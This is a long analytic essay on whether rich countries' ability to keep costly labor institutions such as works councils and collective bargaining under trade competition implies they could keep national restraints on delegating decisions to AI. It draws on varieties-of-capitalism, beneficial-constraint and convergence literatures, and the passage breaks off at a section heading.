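# Whether the Persistence of Labor Institutions Under Trade Competition Transfers to AI Delegation

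## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Rich countries regulate work in different ways, and decades of open trade have not made them alike. German employees can elect a works council, which management must consult and which can block some decisions. In Sweden, agreements between unions and employers set pay and conditions for most of the workforce. American law does not provide for works councils, and most American employers set pay without a union. The German and Swedish rules cost employers money, but both countries kept them while their firms competed with firms from countries without such rules.

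Some people reason that if a country could keep its own labor rules under trade competition, it can also keep its own limits on how many decisions it hands over to AI systems.

Germany and Sweden were both exposed to trade competition. Germany's exports were 41.4% of its output in 2024, compared with 11.1% for the United States, according to Factshot's *How trade-dependent is the economy?*, a page of World Bank figures. Sweden's total trade was about 102% of its output at the end of 2025, according to the country table in CEIC's *Germany Total Trade of Goods & Services*.

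Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a version of the inference. He cites the political economists Peter Hall and David Soskice, who divided rich countries into coordinated market economies, such as Germany, where firms rely on lasting cooperation, and liberal ones, such as the United States, where firms rely on markets. He suggests that the European Union, with its history of workers' rights and job security, may absorb the shocks of AI better than other places, and he expects AI to keep spreading at different speeds under different regimes.

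He is arguing against Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who expect in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will push firms and states to hand decisions to AI. Firms that insist on strict human oversight, and states that rely on people for defense or regulation, would lose ground to rivals that do not. They think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence over the economy and the state.

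Much policy depends on who is right. If national differences can last, a parliament that wants people to keep making certain decisions can pass a national law to that effect. If they cannot, such a law at best delays delegation to AI, and only an international agreement would do more.

### Labor institutions, delegation and restraint

*Labor institutions* are the laws and organizations that govern work. In collective bargaining, the most familiar of them, unions and employers negotiate an agreement that fixes pay and conditions for a firm or a whole industry. *Employment protection* means rules that make dismissal slower or more expensive. *Codetermination* gives workers a legal right to seats on company boards, or to a say in management through works councils. Böckler Impuls (2025), a newsletter from a foundation close to the German unions, reports that about 43% of German employees had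 a works council in 2024. Vocational training systems are also labor institutions.

Collective bargaining coverage is the share of employees whose terms a collective agreement sets, while union density is the share who are union members. Density can fall while coverage stays stable. Fransson and Kjellberg (2026) report in *Sweden*, published for the European Trade Union Institute, that Swedish coverage held at 88–90% over many years, while density among blue-collar workers fell from 77% in 2006 to 58% in 2024.

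*Delegation to AI* means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person used to make. This goes further than using AI as a tool. The German employment research institute IAB (2026) mentions drafting texts, presentations and analyses as likely office uses of generative AI. An employee who asks for a draft, reads it and changes it still makes the decisions. A bank that lets a system approve or refuse loans without an employee looking at the application has delegated the decision. Some cases fall in between. If a loan officer signs whatever the system recommends, the bank has delegated the decision in practice, even though the officer's name is on the form.

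The IAB cites an estimate that 31% of workers in Germany used AI in their jobs in 2025, but this figure measures use, not delegation. A country could have heavy use and little delegation, or the reverse.

A *restraint on delegation* is a law, contract or custom that reserves some decisions for people or requires a person to approve them. One example would be a law requiring the bank to have an employee decide every loan application. Kulveit and colleagues discuss others, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI ownership of assets. They doubt such rules would hold, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by getting around it.

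That doubt is why this report defines *persistence* strictly. A national institution persists if it keeps its function, and not only its name, under competition from countries without it. The loan officer who signs everything satisfies the letter of the law but defeats its purpose, and a works council that never wins an argument is in much the same position. For labor institutions, the test is *employer discretion*, meaning how freely employers can set pay, hours, hiring and dismissal, whatever the formal rules.

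*Divergence*, by contrast, means that countries at similar levels of wealth and technology keep lastingly different institutions. Countries can remain far apart while all of them drift in the same direction, so divergence can last where persistence fails. Average bargaining coverage in OECD countries fell from 47% in 1985 to about a third in 2023/24, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Coverage held fairly steady in most of Western Europe, but Germany was among the exceptions. German coverage was 49% in 2024, according to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage*. So Germany and Sweden are rather different cases, though people who draw the inference tend to cite them together. Some scholars deny that the labor institutions survived in any sense that matters.

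### Why a costly rule need not ruin a country

The usual fear about costly rules is a *race to the bottom*, in which countries weaken their rules in turn for fear of losing business to each other. A related complaint, "social dumping", is that low-wage countries force down pay and benefits elsewhere through unfair competition.

In an article for the IMF (1997), the economist Stephen Golub illustrates economists' standard reply with Malaysia and the United States. Suppose that Malaysian wages and productivity in manufacturing are both a tenth of the American level. Low wages then offset low productivity, so on average Malaysian goods cost about as much to make as American ones. Suppose also that Malaysian productivity is somewhat better than a tenth of the American level in textiles and somewhat worse in machinery. Malaysia will then export textiles and import machinery, and both countries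 gain. A country's exports depend on which industries it is relatively productive in, while its overall productivity determines its wages.

When a country adopts a rule that lowers its productivity, its wages grow more slowly or its currency loses value until its goods sell again. The country cannot close, as a firm may when its costs rise above its rivals'. Golub adds that a mandatory benefit such as maternity leave may change only the make-up of pay, with employers giving more leave and less cash. A writer on the economics site Econlib concludes that strict regulation may well mean lower wages, and that voters should know this.

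The adjustment can be slow and unpleasant. Golub acknowledges that exchange rates can make costs diverge from productivity for a while, and a euro country like Germany has no currency of its own to devalue, so it has to adjust through wages and prices. But the reply does change the question. A country with costly rules can nearly always compete at some wage, so one has to ask whether its citizens will accept that wage.

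### The condition for keeping a rule

A country keeps a rule as long as

willingness to pay > gross cost − offsetting benefit,

and as long as the resulting loss does not threaten the country's survival.

*Gross cost* is the output a country loses because of the rule, before subtracting the rule's benefits. For a works council, this is mostly managers' time and delayed decisions. For a restraint on delegation, it is the extra output AI would have produced if people had handed the work over to it. Trade can shift part of the loss abroad, since foreign customers may pay higher prices for the regulated country's goods. Gross cost includes only the part that stays at home.

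*Offsetting benefit* is output that the rule itself adds. Freeman (2007), in *Labor Market Institutions Around the World*, names three ways labor institutions affect performance: they alter incentives, make efficient bargains easier, and increase information, communication and trust. For example, workers may tell a works council about a fault on the production line that they would not report to a manager. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck uses the term *beneficial constraint* for a rule that makes firms more productive by limiting their choices.

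The *net cost* is the gross cost minus the benefit. If it is negative, the benefit exceeds the gross cost, and a country has no economic reason to drop the rule.

*Willingness to pay* is the income citizens would give up to have the rule, for things that output does not measure, such as security or fairness. It can sometimes be observed in wage bargaining. Fransson and Kjellberg report that in the 2025 Swedish pay round, three tech-sector unions gave up half a percentage point of their wage increase for one extra day off a year. A day is a little under half a percent of a 220-day working year, so the members gave up roughly what the lost work was worth. The unions also had to accept a simplified codetermination procedure in firms with at most 50 employees and no union representation, after rejecting a broader version two years earlier. They were evidently willing to trade away some codetermination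 in those firms.

*Survival* means the country's ability to defend itself against conquest or coercion. It is separate from the inequality because it overrides the inequality. Citizens may be glad to pay for a rule and still lose it if paying leaves their country unable to resist a neighboring one.

Economists have written about parts of this condition for a long time. Morris Altman, partly following Freeman, argues that costly labor standards can last in a free market where they produce results that people prefer, and that a firm with high standards survives if efficiency gains offset the added cost. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren 2023) comes closest to a formal version. In its model, a government sets a standard for working conditions, and citizens care about both wages and conditions. A stricter standard lowers productivity, and in a country without trade, raising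 the standard by 10% lowers real income by 10%. The government tightens the standard until citizens would lose more from any further drop in wages than they would gain in comfort.

In the model, opening the economy to trade then makes standards stricter rather than starting a race to the bottom, because trade raises incomes and people with higher incomes want better conditions. A weaker race to the bottom can occur when more countries join the world market. Standards slip if the newcomers' workers have very similar skills and improve if their skills are very different.

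Two simplifications limit what we can conclude about AI from the model. Im and McLaren deliberately exclude rules that raise productivity, so the offsetting benefit is zero by assumption. Welfare depends only on wages and working conditions, so the model also leaves out military threats.

In this invented example, a country has an average income of $50,000. Its works council law costs $600 per person each year in slower decisions but returns $400 because workers stay longer and report problems sooner, so the net cost is $200. If citizens would give up as much as $500 per person to keep the law, it survives with a margin of $300. Without the $400 benefit, the net cost would be $600 and the law would not survive.

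The condition treats a country as a single decision-maker with one budget, but the people who value a rule are often not the people who pay for it. A well-organized minority can preserve a rule that most citizens would drop, or end one that most would pay to keep. The inequality therefore describes the long-run pressure on a rule, but does not predict when it will be repealed.

### Three proposed differences between labor rules and limits on AI

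People who reject the inference from labor to AI can accept the whole labor record, including that Germany and Sweden kept their rules, and still argue that a restraint on delegation would be harder to keep under competition. They have proposed three differences between the two cases, and each one changes a different part of the condition.

A labor rule governs how firms treat people who go on working, and those people may respond with more effort or candor, which offsets some of the rule's cost. A restraint on delegation keeps a person in a job that a machine could do, perhaps better. If the person adds nothing, the offsetting benefit is zero, and in the invented country a law on loan decisions with the same gross cost of $600 and the same willingness to pay of $500 would fail. The benefit may not be zero, however. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility (2026)* treats human labor as a source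 of adaptability and institutional continuity, which an organization loses when it replaces its trained staff.

**Larger and faster gains.** This disanalogy concerns the gross cost. An extra day off costs a day's work, this year and in twenty years. The cost of a restraint on delegation depends on what AI could do without it, so the cost grows whenever AI improves, even if the law stays the same. Suppose the loan law does bring the full $400 of benefits, but its gross cost doubles to $1,200. The net cost is now $800, and citizens who were content to pay $200 must reconsider. The speed of AI's gains matters as well as their size, because wages, habits and laws adjust slowly. However, if willingness to pay rises with income, as it does for working conditions in the model of Im and McLaren, a country that restrains AI and still grows richer may be willing to pay more for the restraint than before.

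**Military weight.** Works councils have little bearing on who wins a war. Delegation to AI might have a great deal, through weapons, intelligence or the size of the economy that pays for them, so the survival clause applies here. In the example, the loan law could cost a bearable $200 and remain popular, and a government could still repeal it, along with every similar law, because a rival without such laws was pulling ahead. The clause also makes a different comparison from the rest of the condition. A defense ministry has to consider how rich neighboring countries are, which citizens can ignore when they weigh a rule against their own income. Fear of a rival may lead a government to repeal these laws even where the danger is slight. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that rivalry lets people portray caution about AI as "geopolitical weakness rather than institutional prudence".

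Of the differences between the labor case and AI delegation, the military one, if real, matters most because it would leave citizens unable to choose restraint. A missing benefit or a growing cost makes restraint more expensive, but a country that cares enough can keep paying for it, as it does for other things it values. The military difference is also the one on which the labor case offers the least guidance, since Germany and Sweden kept their labor rules while trading among allies.

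## The view that national labor institutions survive trade competition

Germany and Sweden still have their labor institutions, but this alone does not show that trade is harmless to them, because trade may need more time to weaken them. The case for persistence is stronger if something about trade, or about the institutions themselves, keeps them in place. Whether the case extends to AI depends on what keeps them there.

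### Institutions that depend on each other

The best-known explanation comes from Hall and Soskice's 2001 essay *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, which introduced the division between liberal and coordinated market economies. It starts from the firm's need for cooperation from workers, lenders, suppliers and sometimes rivals. In liberal economies, firms get this cooperation mainly through contracts, competition and orders from management. In coordinated economies, they rely on lasting relationships that unions, works councils and employers' associations help maintain. The essay classes six large rich countries as liberal, including the United States and Britain, and ten as coordinated, including Germany, Sweden and Japan. France, Italy and four others fit neither type well.

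Two institutions are *complementary* if the presence of one raises the returns from the other. For instance, long-term employment works better where firms can still raise money after a bad year, because they can then keep their skilled workers through a recession.

German institutions depend on one another, as the example of a machine tool maker shows. Its investors get inside information about the firm through supervisory boards, suppliers and industry associations, so it does not lose its funding when its accounts are poor. The firm can therefore promise long-term jobs, and a works council with a say over layoffs makes the promise believable. Workers who expect to stay have a reason to learn skills that are useful only in that firm or industry.

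The firm has to invest in training too, and a rival could hire its apprentices away as soon as they finish. Industry-wide wage agreements reduce this risk by setting similar pay for similar skills, so the rival can offer little extra. Employers' associations press large firms to take on apprentices. They also agree with the unions on what apprentices in each trade should learn, so that those the firm does not keep can find work elsewhere.

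The firm's workers come to know its machines well enough to see how to improve them, and feel secure enough to suggest changes that might affect their own jobs. Hall and Soskice call the result *incremental innovation*, meaning steady, small improvements to existing products and methods. It matters most for goods like machine tools, engines and factory equipment.

American institutions also complement one another, but they favor *radical innovation*, meaning new products or major changes in production. An American firm can hire specialists for a new product line and dismiss them if it fails. Workers who expect to change jobs learn general skills they can use at other firms, and venture capitalists fund scientists who want to start companies.

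Hall and Soskice expect many employers in coordinated economies to defend rules that American employers would fight. A German employer who got rid of the works council would not gain American flexibility, because the firm would still lack American capital markets and a large supply of mobile specialists. Its workers would also have less reason to learn to use its machines.

### Why trade can widen the differences

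Countries export what they are relatively good at making, and in this account institutions help determine what that is. Hall and Soskice call this *comparative institutional advantage*. Trade lets Germany make more machinery and buy more of its software and biotechnology abroad. The industries that rely on German institutions then grow, and more employers and workers have a stake in keeping those institutions.

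A firm can also move part of its work to a country whose institutions suit it. Hall and Soskice cite Nissan, which put design facilities in California, and German drug companies that opened research laboratories in the United States. Such moves relieve the pressure to change the rules at home. A firm that depends on skilled workers and close suppliers also has less to gain from moving to a low-wage country, where it would find neither.

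As evidence, they used European patent data from thirty technology classes. For each country, they subtracted a class's share of all patents worldwide from its share of the country's patents, so a positive figure marks a specialty. Germany specialized in fields such as mechanical engineering, transport and machine tools, and the United States in biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications. The two countries' profiles were nearly opposite in both 1983–84 and 1993–94.

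The patents fit the theory, but they would look much the same if each country had stayed in industries where it was already strong. German engineering flourished before Germany had works council laws. The comparison also covers only two countries, which Hall and Soskice chose because they are the clearest examples of the two types.

Neither the liberal nor the coordinated economies were clearly richer. Income per head in 1985–97 averaged about $16,900 in the liberal economies and $17,900 in the coordinated ones. The liberal economies grew faster from 1985 to 1998, at 3.2% a year against 2.3%, but most of that gap came from Ireland's boom. Without Ireland, the liberal average is 2.5%.

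Union membership also changed roughly as Hall and Soskice would predict. Between 1950–73 and 1985–92, average union density fell from 39% to 34% in the liberal economies and rose from 49% to 57% in the coordinated ones. But most of the rise came from Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Belgium. Density barely changed in Germany, and it fell in Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The data end in 1992, and German bargaining coverage has since fallen to about half of employees.

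Hall and Soskice worried more about finance than about trade. Foreign investors cannot watch a German firm closely, so they want published accounts and high returns. In the late 1990s some large German banks and insurers were withdrawing from their old ties to industry, and the government cut the tax on selling shareholdings. If hostile takeovers became common, managers would have to protect the share price, and workers would have less reason to trust their promises of long-term employment. Hall and Soskice expected these changes to happen slowly enough for firms to keep much of their old strategy. Critics thought their approach neglected institutional change, and Hall and Thelen later extended it to cover such change in *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism*.

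The worry about finance points to a weakness in the whole mechanism. If each institution raises the value of the others, losing one lowers the value of the rest. Complementarity protects a system against small reforms that nobody has much reason to want, but it can also spread the damage when a large shock breaks one institution.

### Rules that make firms more productive

Hall and Soskice explain why firms make good use of the rules they have. In *Beneficial Constraints*, Streeck (1997) makes the stronger claim that firms can need rules they would never choose. He argues that an economy performs well only if society can stop people from pursuing their own advantage in some of the ways they would like. He is explicit that he means economic benefits, not moral ones.

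Training is one example. Suppose training an apprentice costs a firm $20,000 and raises her output by $30,000 over the following years. The training is worth its cost, but a rival that spent nothing on it can hire her away with a slightly higher wage and collect the $30,000. Each firm would therefore rather let others do the training, and if they all do so, no apprentices are trained. A rule that requires every firm to train, or a common pay scale that makes poaching difficult, leaves them all better off.

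Trust raises a similar problem. A manager may promise not to use workers' suggestions to cut their jobs, but she will be tempted to break that promise once she has the suggestions. Workers foresee this and keep quiet. If the law makes dismissal difficult, they have more reason to believe her, so the manager benefits from the restriction.

High wage floors can also push firms toward quality. An employer who must pay even the least skilled workers well cannot make money from cheap, standardized goods. The firm can train its workers until their output justifies the pay and compete on quality instead of price, but it can also close or move production abroad. The remaining firms will look productive partly because the others have gone, and people the others would have hired may have no job. A fair estimate of the offsetting benefit has to account for any such job losses.

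In *Beneficial Constraints*, a reply that borrows Streeck's title, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1998) accepts most of this but asks who benefits. He draws economic performance as a curve that rises as society constrains the market, peaks and then falls. Employers' interests follow a similar curve that peaks earlier, because employers care mainly about profit, while Wright's measure of performance also includes job security, quality of life and the harm that firms do to outsiders. Between the two peaks, further constraints help society as a whole but hurt employers.

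Wright argues that employers would choose the level of constraint that is best for society over no constraints at all if those were the only options. In practice, they can press for something in between. Their enthusiasm for deregulation may therefore reflect a sound understanding of their interests rather than a mistake about economics.

In Wright's account, the outcome depends on who has power, and the rules affect this because unions and works councils strengthen workers. If workers' power rises quickly as rules accumulate, they can push the rules past the level employers prefer, perhaps to the social optimum. If it rises slowly, the rules settle near the employers' level. Wright does not know which case is more realistic.

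His measure of performance combines the extra output from better training with the value that workers place on job security. Under the condition in the previous section, the first is an offsetting benefit and the second is part of workers' willingness to pay. Employers may share in the extra output, but they have little reason to pay for the security, so a rule with a real offsetting benefit can still have determined opponents.

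Streeck's theory also implies that such rules are hard to design on purpose. As Wright restates it, most beneficial constraints arose for other reasons, and people often discover their economic value only later, as they did with German craft apprenticeships. Wright points out that this does not justify keeping every constraint. If a rule does harm today and is as likely to do harm as good in the future, removing it is the better choice. He suggests that defenders could instead argue that institutions take time to build, so removing a useful one by mistake does more harm than keeping a useless one for too long.

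### Paying for a rule through lower wages or a cheaper currency

Streeck's argument applies only to rules that add output. A country can also keep a rule that adds no output if its people accept a lower income, because a country, unlike a firm, cannot go out of business. In *Competitiveness*, the economist Paul Krugman (1994) stressed this difference in response to politicians who compared nations to large corporations.

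Suppose a worker earns 50,000 crowns a year making 100 machine parts, and a crown is worth one dollar. Labor costs $500 per part, the same as abroad. Parliament then passes a rule that reduces output per worker by 5% in every industry. The worker now makes 95 parts a year, labor costs rise to about $526 per part, and foreign customers begin to buy elsewhere.

If wages fall by 5%, to 47,500 crowns, the labor cost returns to $500. Wages can also stay at 50,000 crowns while the crown falls to 95 cents. The part then costs $500 abroad again, but imports cost about 5% more in crowns. So do goods made at home, because each one now takes more labor. In both cases exporters can sell again, and workers can buy about 5% less than before, which matches the output lost to the rule.

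A firm that adopted the same practice alone could not adjust in this way. Its costs would not move the exchange rate, and if it cut wages, workers who did not value the practice would leave for firms that still paid 50,000 crowns. So a rule that would ruin one firm can be affordable when it applies to a whole country.

Krugman also checked whether trade competition had caused a further loss. If a country must keep cutting its prices to export, the purchasing power of its output grows more slowly than the output itself. In the United States, output per hour grew 0.73% a year between 1973 and 1990, and purchasing power grew 0.65%. Both had grown by about 1.9% a year between 1959 and 1973. Slower productivity growth at home thus explained 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power, and Krugman reports similar results for Japan and the European Community. But the United States exported only about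 a tenth of its output. Germany exports around four times that share, so worse export prices would hurt it more.

When workers value what a labor rule gives them, part of the fall in their wages is payment for that benefit. Gruber (1994), writing about mandatory maternity benefits and drawing on work by Lawrence Summers, describes the limiting case, in which employees value a benefit at its full cost, wages fall by that amount, and the economy loses no efficiency. Suppose a benefit costs employers $1,000 per worker. Workers who value it at $1,000 will accept $1,000 less in pay, so employers have no reason to hire fewer of them. If workers value it at only $400, the other $600 acts like a tax on employment.

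The adjustment fails if wages cannot fall. A minimum wage or a collective agreement can hold them up, and a country that uses the euro cannot devalue its currency instead. Employers then hire fewer people, and unemployment rises. Krugman himself found it persuasive that taxes and regulations had made European employers reluctant to create jobs. Some labor rules both raise employers' costs and prevent the fall in wages that would offset them.

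### Evidence that several systems perform about equally well

If these mechanisms work, rich countries with different labor institutions should have similar incomes and rarely copy each other's institutions. The labor economist Richard Freeman looks for both patterns in *Single Peaked Vs. Diversified Capitalism* (2000). He pictures each set of institutions as a place on a landscape whose height is economic performance. If the landscape has one peak, every country gains by moving toward it, but if it has several peaks or a broad plateau, countries can reasonably stay where they are.

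Freeman found that labor institutions have large effects on how evenly a country distributes pay. He and Anders Björklund compared people with two parents of Swedish descent in Sweden and the United States. Earnings among the Swedish Americans were nearly as unequal as among Americans in general, though the researchers had expected inequality to fall between the levels of the two countries. Immigrants to Sweden had Swedish levels of inequality. Collective bargaining therefore seems to matter more for inequality than who the workers are.

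The effects on efficiency were small and hard to detect. About two-thirds of the studies Freeman reviewed found that unionized plants were more productive, though not by enough to cover the extra cost of the union, and the other third found that they were less productive. Later studies use better methods to isolate the effects of codetermination and job protection.

Countries that moved toward the American model did not gain on the others. New Zealand deregulated more radically than any other rich country Freeman considered, yet its income per head went from 11% below Australia's in 1980 to about 20% below in 1996. Britain, which also reformed heavily, slipped from 16th to 18th among rich countries between 1980 and 1997. Freeman concedes that countries often reform because they are already in trouble, and that both might have done worse without the reforms.

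The most useful figures on convergence are in a later paper, Freeman's *Institutional Differences and Economic Performance Among OECD Countries* (2002). He used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, to measure how much rich countries differed. A higher figure means countries differ more relative to the average.

| Measure | Early figure | Late figure |
|---|---|---|
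| Fraser Institute index of market freedom | 0.19 (1975) | 0.05 (1997) |
| Collective bargaining coverage | 0.30 (1980) | 0.39 (1990s) |
| Union density | 0.41 (1980) | 0.59 (1997) |

The Fraser Institute's market-freedom index provides some evidence against the persistence view. The institute, a think tank that favors free markets, scores countries on factors such as property rights, taxes and government spending. Over about twenty years, the variation in scores among rich countries fell by about three-quarters as other countries moved toward the American end of the scale. Freeman points out that the index stops at 100, so countries bunch together as their scores rise. This explains part of the fall in variation, but the scores did rise, as people who expect convergence would predict. Job-protection rules also grew more alike in the 1990s, as the strictest countries loosened theirs.

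Collective bargaining became more diverse across countries, and Freeman thinks countries may be drifting toward either nearly full coverage or hardly any. The figure for union density is weaker evidence than it looks, because average density fell, and a lower average raises the coefficient of variation even if the gaps between countries stay the same. Coverage is better evidence, since it fell in only five countries and was roughly stable in the rest. But a country can have wide coverage while its agreements leave employers free to do much as they like, an objection Lucio Baccaro and Chris Howell have raised against the persistence view. In France, density fell from 22% to 10% while coverage rose from 85% to 95%, because the law extends union contracts to firms without unions.

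Freeman also tested whether freer markets made rich countries richer, using data on 23 countries at five-year intervals from 1970. Countries with freer markets had higher incomes and more employment, but these links could reflect other lasting differences between the countries. When he compared each country with itself over time, nearly all of them disappeared, though an effect on unemployment remained. Among poorer countries, freer markets were still associated with higher income. Freeman concludes that once a country has secure property and the rule of law, it has considerable freedom in how it arranges its other institutions. With so few countries and such a broad index of market freedom, he could have missed a moderate effect, though probably not a very large one.

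He gives several reasons why institutional differences can last. Changing institutions is expensive, and societies differ in how much they value equality and security. People can also bargain around an inefficient rule. If a worker has a legal right to a job that no longer produces anything useful, the employer can pay the worker to leave. The job ends, just as it would under American law, but the worker receives some of the gain. This is the Coase theorem, which holds when bargaining costs are low.

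### What these mechanisms would need in order to protect limits on AI delegation

Complementarity could protect a restraint on delegation if some firms did better business because people made the decisions. A bank's loan officers, for example, might learn things about local companies that improve its later lending. Other institutions would also have to make the officers' judgment more valuable, as German training makes secure employment more valuable. Hall and Soskice acknowledge that some non-market institutions merely reduce efficiency, so being an established national practice would not be enough to protect a restraint. Employers lobbying to keep a restraint would be one sign that complementarity protected it. AI could also weaken the existing German arrangement if firms came to get their small improvements from AI systems instead of from experienced workers.

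Streeck's argument applies only if firms, left to themselves, would delegate more to AI than is good for them as a group. This could plausibly happen with junior work. A law firm that gives its junior work to AI saves on salaries and can later hire experienced lawyers whom other firms trained. If every firm does this, experienced lawyers eventually become scarce. A rule reserving some junior work for people could then leave firms better off, but only as long as experienced lawyers do some work better than AI.

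Wright's point about power is more troubling for AI delegation than for labor institutions. A works council strengthens the people who want to keep it. A restraint on delegation also does this while it holds, but each exception removes some of the employees who would have defended the rest of the restraint.

Adjustment through wages carries over most easily, because it does not require the restraint to add any output. But the loss of income may keep growing, whereas the rule in the machine-parts example costs 5% once. If a restraint instead reduced annual growth in income from 3% to 1%, people would be about a third poorer after twenty years than they could have been, though still 22% richer than when they started. For the restraint to last, they would have to keep accepting this as other countries pulled ahead, and the workers and investors with the most to gain abroad would have to stay.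 Krugman's argument also covers only living standards. He grants that countries compete for status and power, and that faster growth raises a country's political rank.

Freeman's results apply only within the range of institutions that rich countries have tried. He remarks that multiplying the American minimum wage by ten would close much of the economy. Nobody can tell from labor data whether a broad limit on AI delegation resembles an ordinary minimum wage or one ten times higher.

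Labor institutions last partly because people can bargain around their rules, but the same kind of bargaining could defeat a restraint on AI delegation. A union with a legal right to veto the use of AI for certain decisions could sell its consent, much as a worker with a protected job can accept a payment to leave. Its members would be better off and output would not suffer, but AI would make the decisions. Such a deal is tolerable in the case of job protection, because much of the purpose is to compensate workers. If the purpose is to keep people in charge, parliament would have to forbid the sale, and the country would then bear the full net cost of the rule.

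## The view that labor institutions kept their form and lost their substance

The arguments for persistence assume that German works councils and Swedish pay agreements still limit what employers can do. Lucio Baccaro and Chris Howell, who study labor relations, think these limits have weakened a great deal. In *A Common Neoliberal Trajectory* (2011), they accept that rich countries still have different institutions but argue that employer discretion has grown in all of them, because institutions can keep their form while their function changes.

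For them, employer discretion also includes how employers organize work. Discretion grows when laws and agreements rule out fewer of an employer's options, whether or not the employer uses the new ones.

Discretion can grow through deregulation, when a government repeals a rule or lets firms opt out of it. It can also grow through *conversion*, the political scientist Kathleen Thelen's term for an institution that stays in place but comes to serve a different purpose.

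### What changed in fifteen countries

Baccaro and Howell compared twelve Western European countries, Australia, Canada and the United States from 1974 to 2005. They used five indicators: union density, the level of bargaining, the coordination of wage bargaining, union and employer involvement in government policy, and working days lost to strikes.

Union density fell by an average of 0.39 percentage points a year, or about 12 points over the period. Only Belgium and Norway showed no clear decline. Strikes became rarer almost everywhere. Baccaro and Howell reject the explanation that unions were strong enough to win without striking, because unions were losing members and wages were growing more slowly than productivity. Bargaining moved modestly toward the individual firm, except in Ireland and Italy. But governments involved unions and employers in policy more often, at least until the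 late 1990s.

To test whether the countries were becoming more alike, the researchers used factor analysis to reduce several related indicators to two underlying scores. One mainly reflected strikes, and the other, which they call *macrocorporatism*, mainly reflected centralized and coordinated bargaining. Between 1974–89 and 1990–2005, the standard deviation across countries halved for strikes, from 1.09 to 0.54, but rose for macrocorporatism, from 0.97 to 1.07.

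Bargaining institutions therefore became less alike, which is consistent with Freeman's figures on bargaining coverage. The claim that they converged in function is based on six country studies.

British governments openly dismantled the old system, and bargaining coverage fell from 70% of employees in 1984 to 40% in 1998. French governments let firms depart from the law and industry agreements if they negotiated the change with staff representatives. Because French unions were weak inside firms, the state allowed works councils and specially appointed employees to sign such deals. By 2005, union delegates signed only half of all firm-level agreements.

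German employers' associations created a type of membership that does not bind a firm to the industry's wage agreement, and by 2004 half the members in Bavaria had it. Membership statistics can fail to show such a change. According to the OECD, the share of private-sector employees whose firms belong to an employers' association fell only from 59% in the 1980s to about 55% in 2023/24. The OECD also warns that high bargaining coverage can hide expired agreements that are still formally valid.

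Baccaro and Howell compare the countries to men losing their hair. An observer can see that all of them are losing it without deciding which ones are bald. This is a fair way to establish the direction of change, but the inference to AI also depends on how much changed, because a labor rule that has lost a tenth of its effect has largely persisted, unlike one that has lost nine-tenths.

### How central bargaining came to restrain wages

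Ireland is their clearest case of conversion. In the classic form of central bargaining, strong unions negotiated for most of the workforce at once. They often accepted moderate wage increases in the most productive industries, but they also narrowed pay differences and helped wages keep up with productivity. Many on the left saw the system as an alternative to letting the market set pay.

Irish unions, employers and governments signed eight national agreements between 1987 and 2008. The unions accepted low wage increases, and in return the government cut income tax. Wages grew more slowly than productivity, so Irish exports became cheaper to produce and foreign companies had more reason to invest.

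Suppose output per worker grows 4% a year while pay grows 2%. After ten years, labor costs per unit of output are about 18% lower. A free labor market might not produce this result, because firms in a boom would raise pay to attract workers. A national agreement can limit pay increases at all of these firms.

The Irish agreements did little for the unions themselves. Union density fell from 53% in 1987 to 35% in 2007, a larger drop than in Britain, where unions had no such partnership with the government. Public social spending fell from 21% of output in 1987 to 16.7% in 2005. When the financial crisis came, the government wanted outright pay cuts, and after the unions refused, it imposed cuts on public employees anyway.

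Irish workers gained lower taxes and many new jobs, so the agreements were not simply a defeat for them. Ireland is also an awkward test of persistence, because its bargaining had been fully decentralized in the early 1980s and Hall and Soskice class it as a liberal economy. The case shows that central bargaining can serve employers, but it is weaker evidence about whether an established system keeps its function under trade competition.

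Sweden is a better test. Central bargaining there nearly collapsed in the 1980s and early 1990s, but unions and employers began rebuilding it in 1997. The new central agreements leave much more to the firm. In the 2010 pay round, only 29% of private-sector employees received a general raise. For another 55%, the central agreement set a sum for raises and left local negotiators to divide it. The remaining 16% had no fixed sum, though most had a guaranteed minimum if local talks failed.

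The old rule that Swedish unions may not strike while an agreement is in force also has a new effect. When central negotiators set most pay, unions could threaten to strike before signing. Now local unions negotiate much of their members' pay after the central agreement has taken effect, when they can no longer strike.

### Germany and Sweden since the 2000s

Baccaro and Howell extended the argument in a 2017 book, *Trajectories of Neoliberal Transformation*, with long studies of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. They had already reported in *Neoliberal Trajectories of European Industrial Relations* (2015) that the financial crisis deepened the trend, as the Irish and Italian governments turned against central bargaining.

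Baccaro and Howell's *Unhinged* (2017), a companion paper to the book, describes how German works councils changed. They once enforced the union's common standards in each firm. From the 1990s, firms threatened to move work abroad, and many councils agreed to lower pay or longer hours in exchange for job security. The councils survived and still protected their members' jobs, but they now helped weaken the industry agreements.

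How much these institutions weakened is uncertain. Many German agreements contain opening clauses, which let a firm depart from the common terms. Baccaro and Howell (2011) report that 75% of workplaces used such clauses in 2004–05, up from 22% five years earlier. *Unhinged* puts the share at just over 20% for manufacturing plants with industry agreements in 2005–07. The two sources may cover different kinds of workplace, but their figures suggest very different amounts of erosion.

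Sweden also fits the argument less well than Germany does. Its formal rules became looser, but the unions' power preserved part of the rules' effect, which is nearly the reverse of keeping form and losing substance. Swedish unions oversee local pay setting, and Baccaro and Howell acknowledge that they are still strong enough to restrain employers. Baccaro and Howell expect this arrangement to be unstable, because union density is falling and is especially low among young workers.

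Outcomes also still differ across countries. German wages lagged behind productivity in the 2000s, while Sweden's growth relied on both exports and household spending from wages. According to the 2011 article, unemployment insurance replaced about 24% of a worker's pay in Ireland and about 90% in Denmark and the Netherlands.

Not every constraint on employers weakened. Hiring temporary workers became easier in Germany, but job protection for regular employees did not decrease, and the country introduced a statutory minimum wage in 2015. Britain adopted a minimum wage and stronger protection against unfair dismissal after 1997. Baccaro and Howell do not measure employer discretion on a common scale that would allow these protections to be weighed against the losses in bargaining. Their evidence for a general decline in collective power is strong, but their claim that employer discretion grew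 everywhere depends more on judgment.

### Rules that firms can escape by leaving

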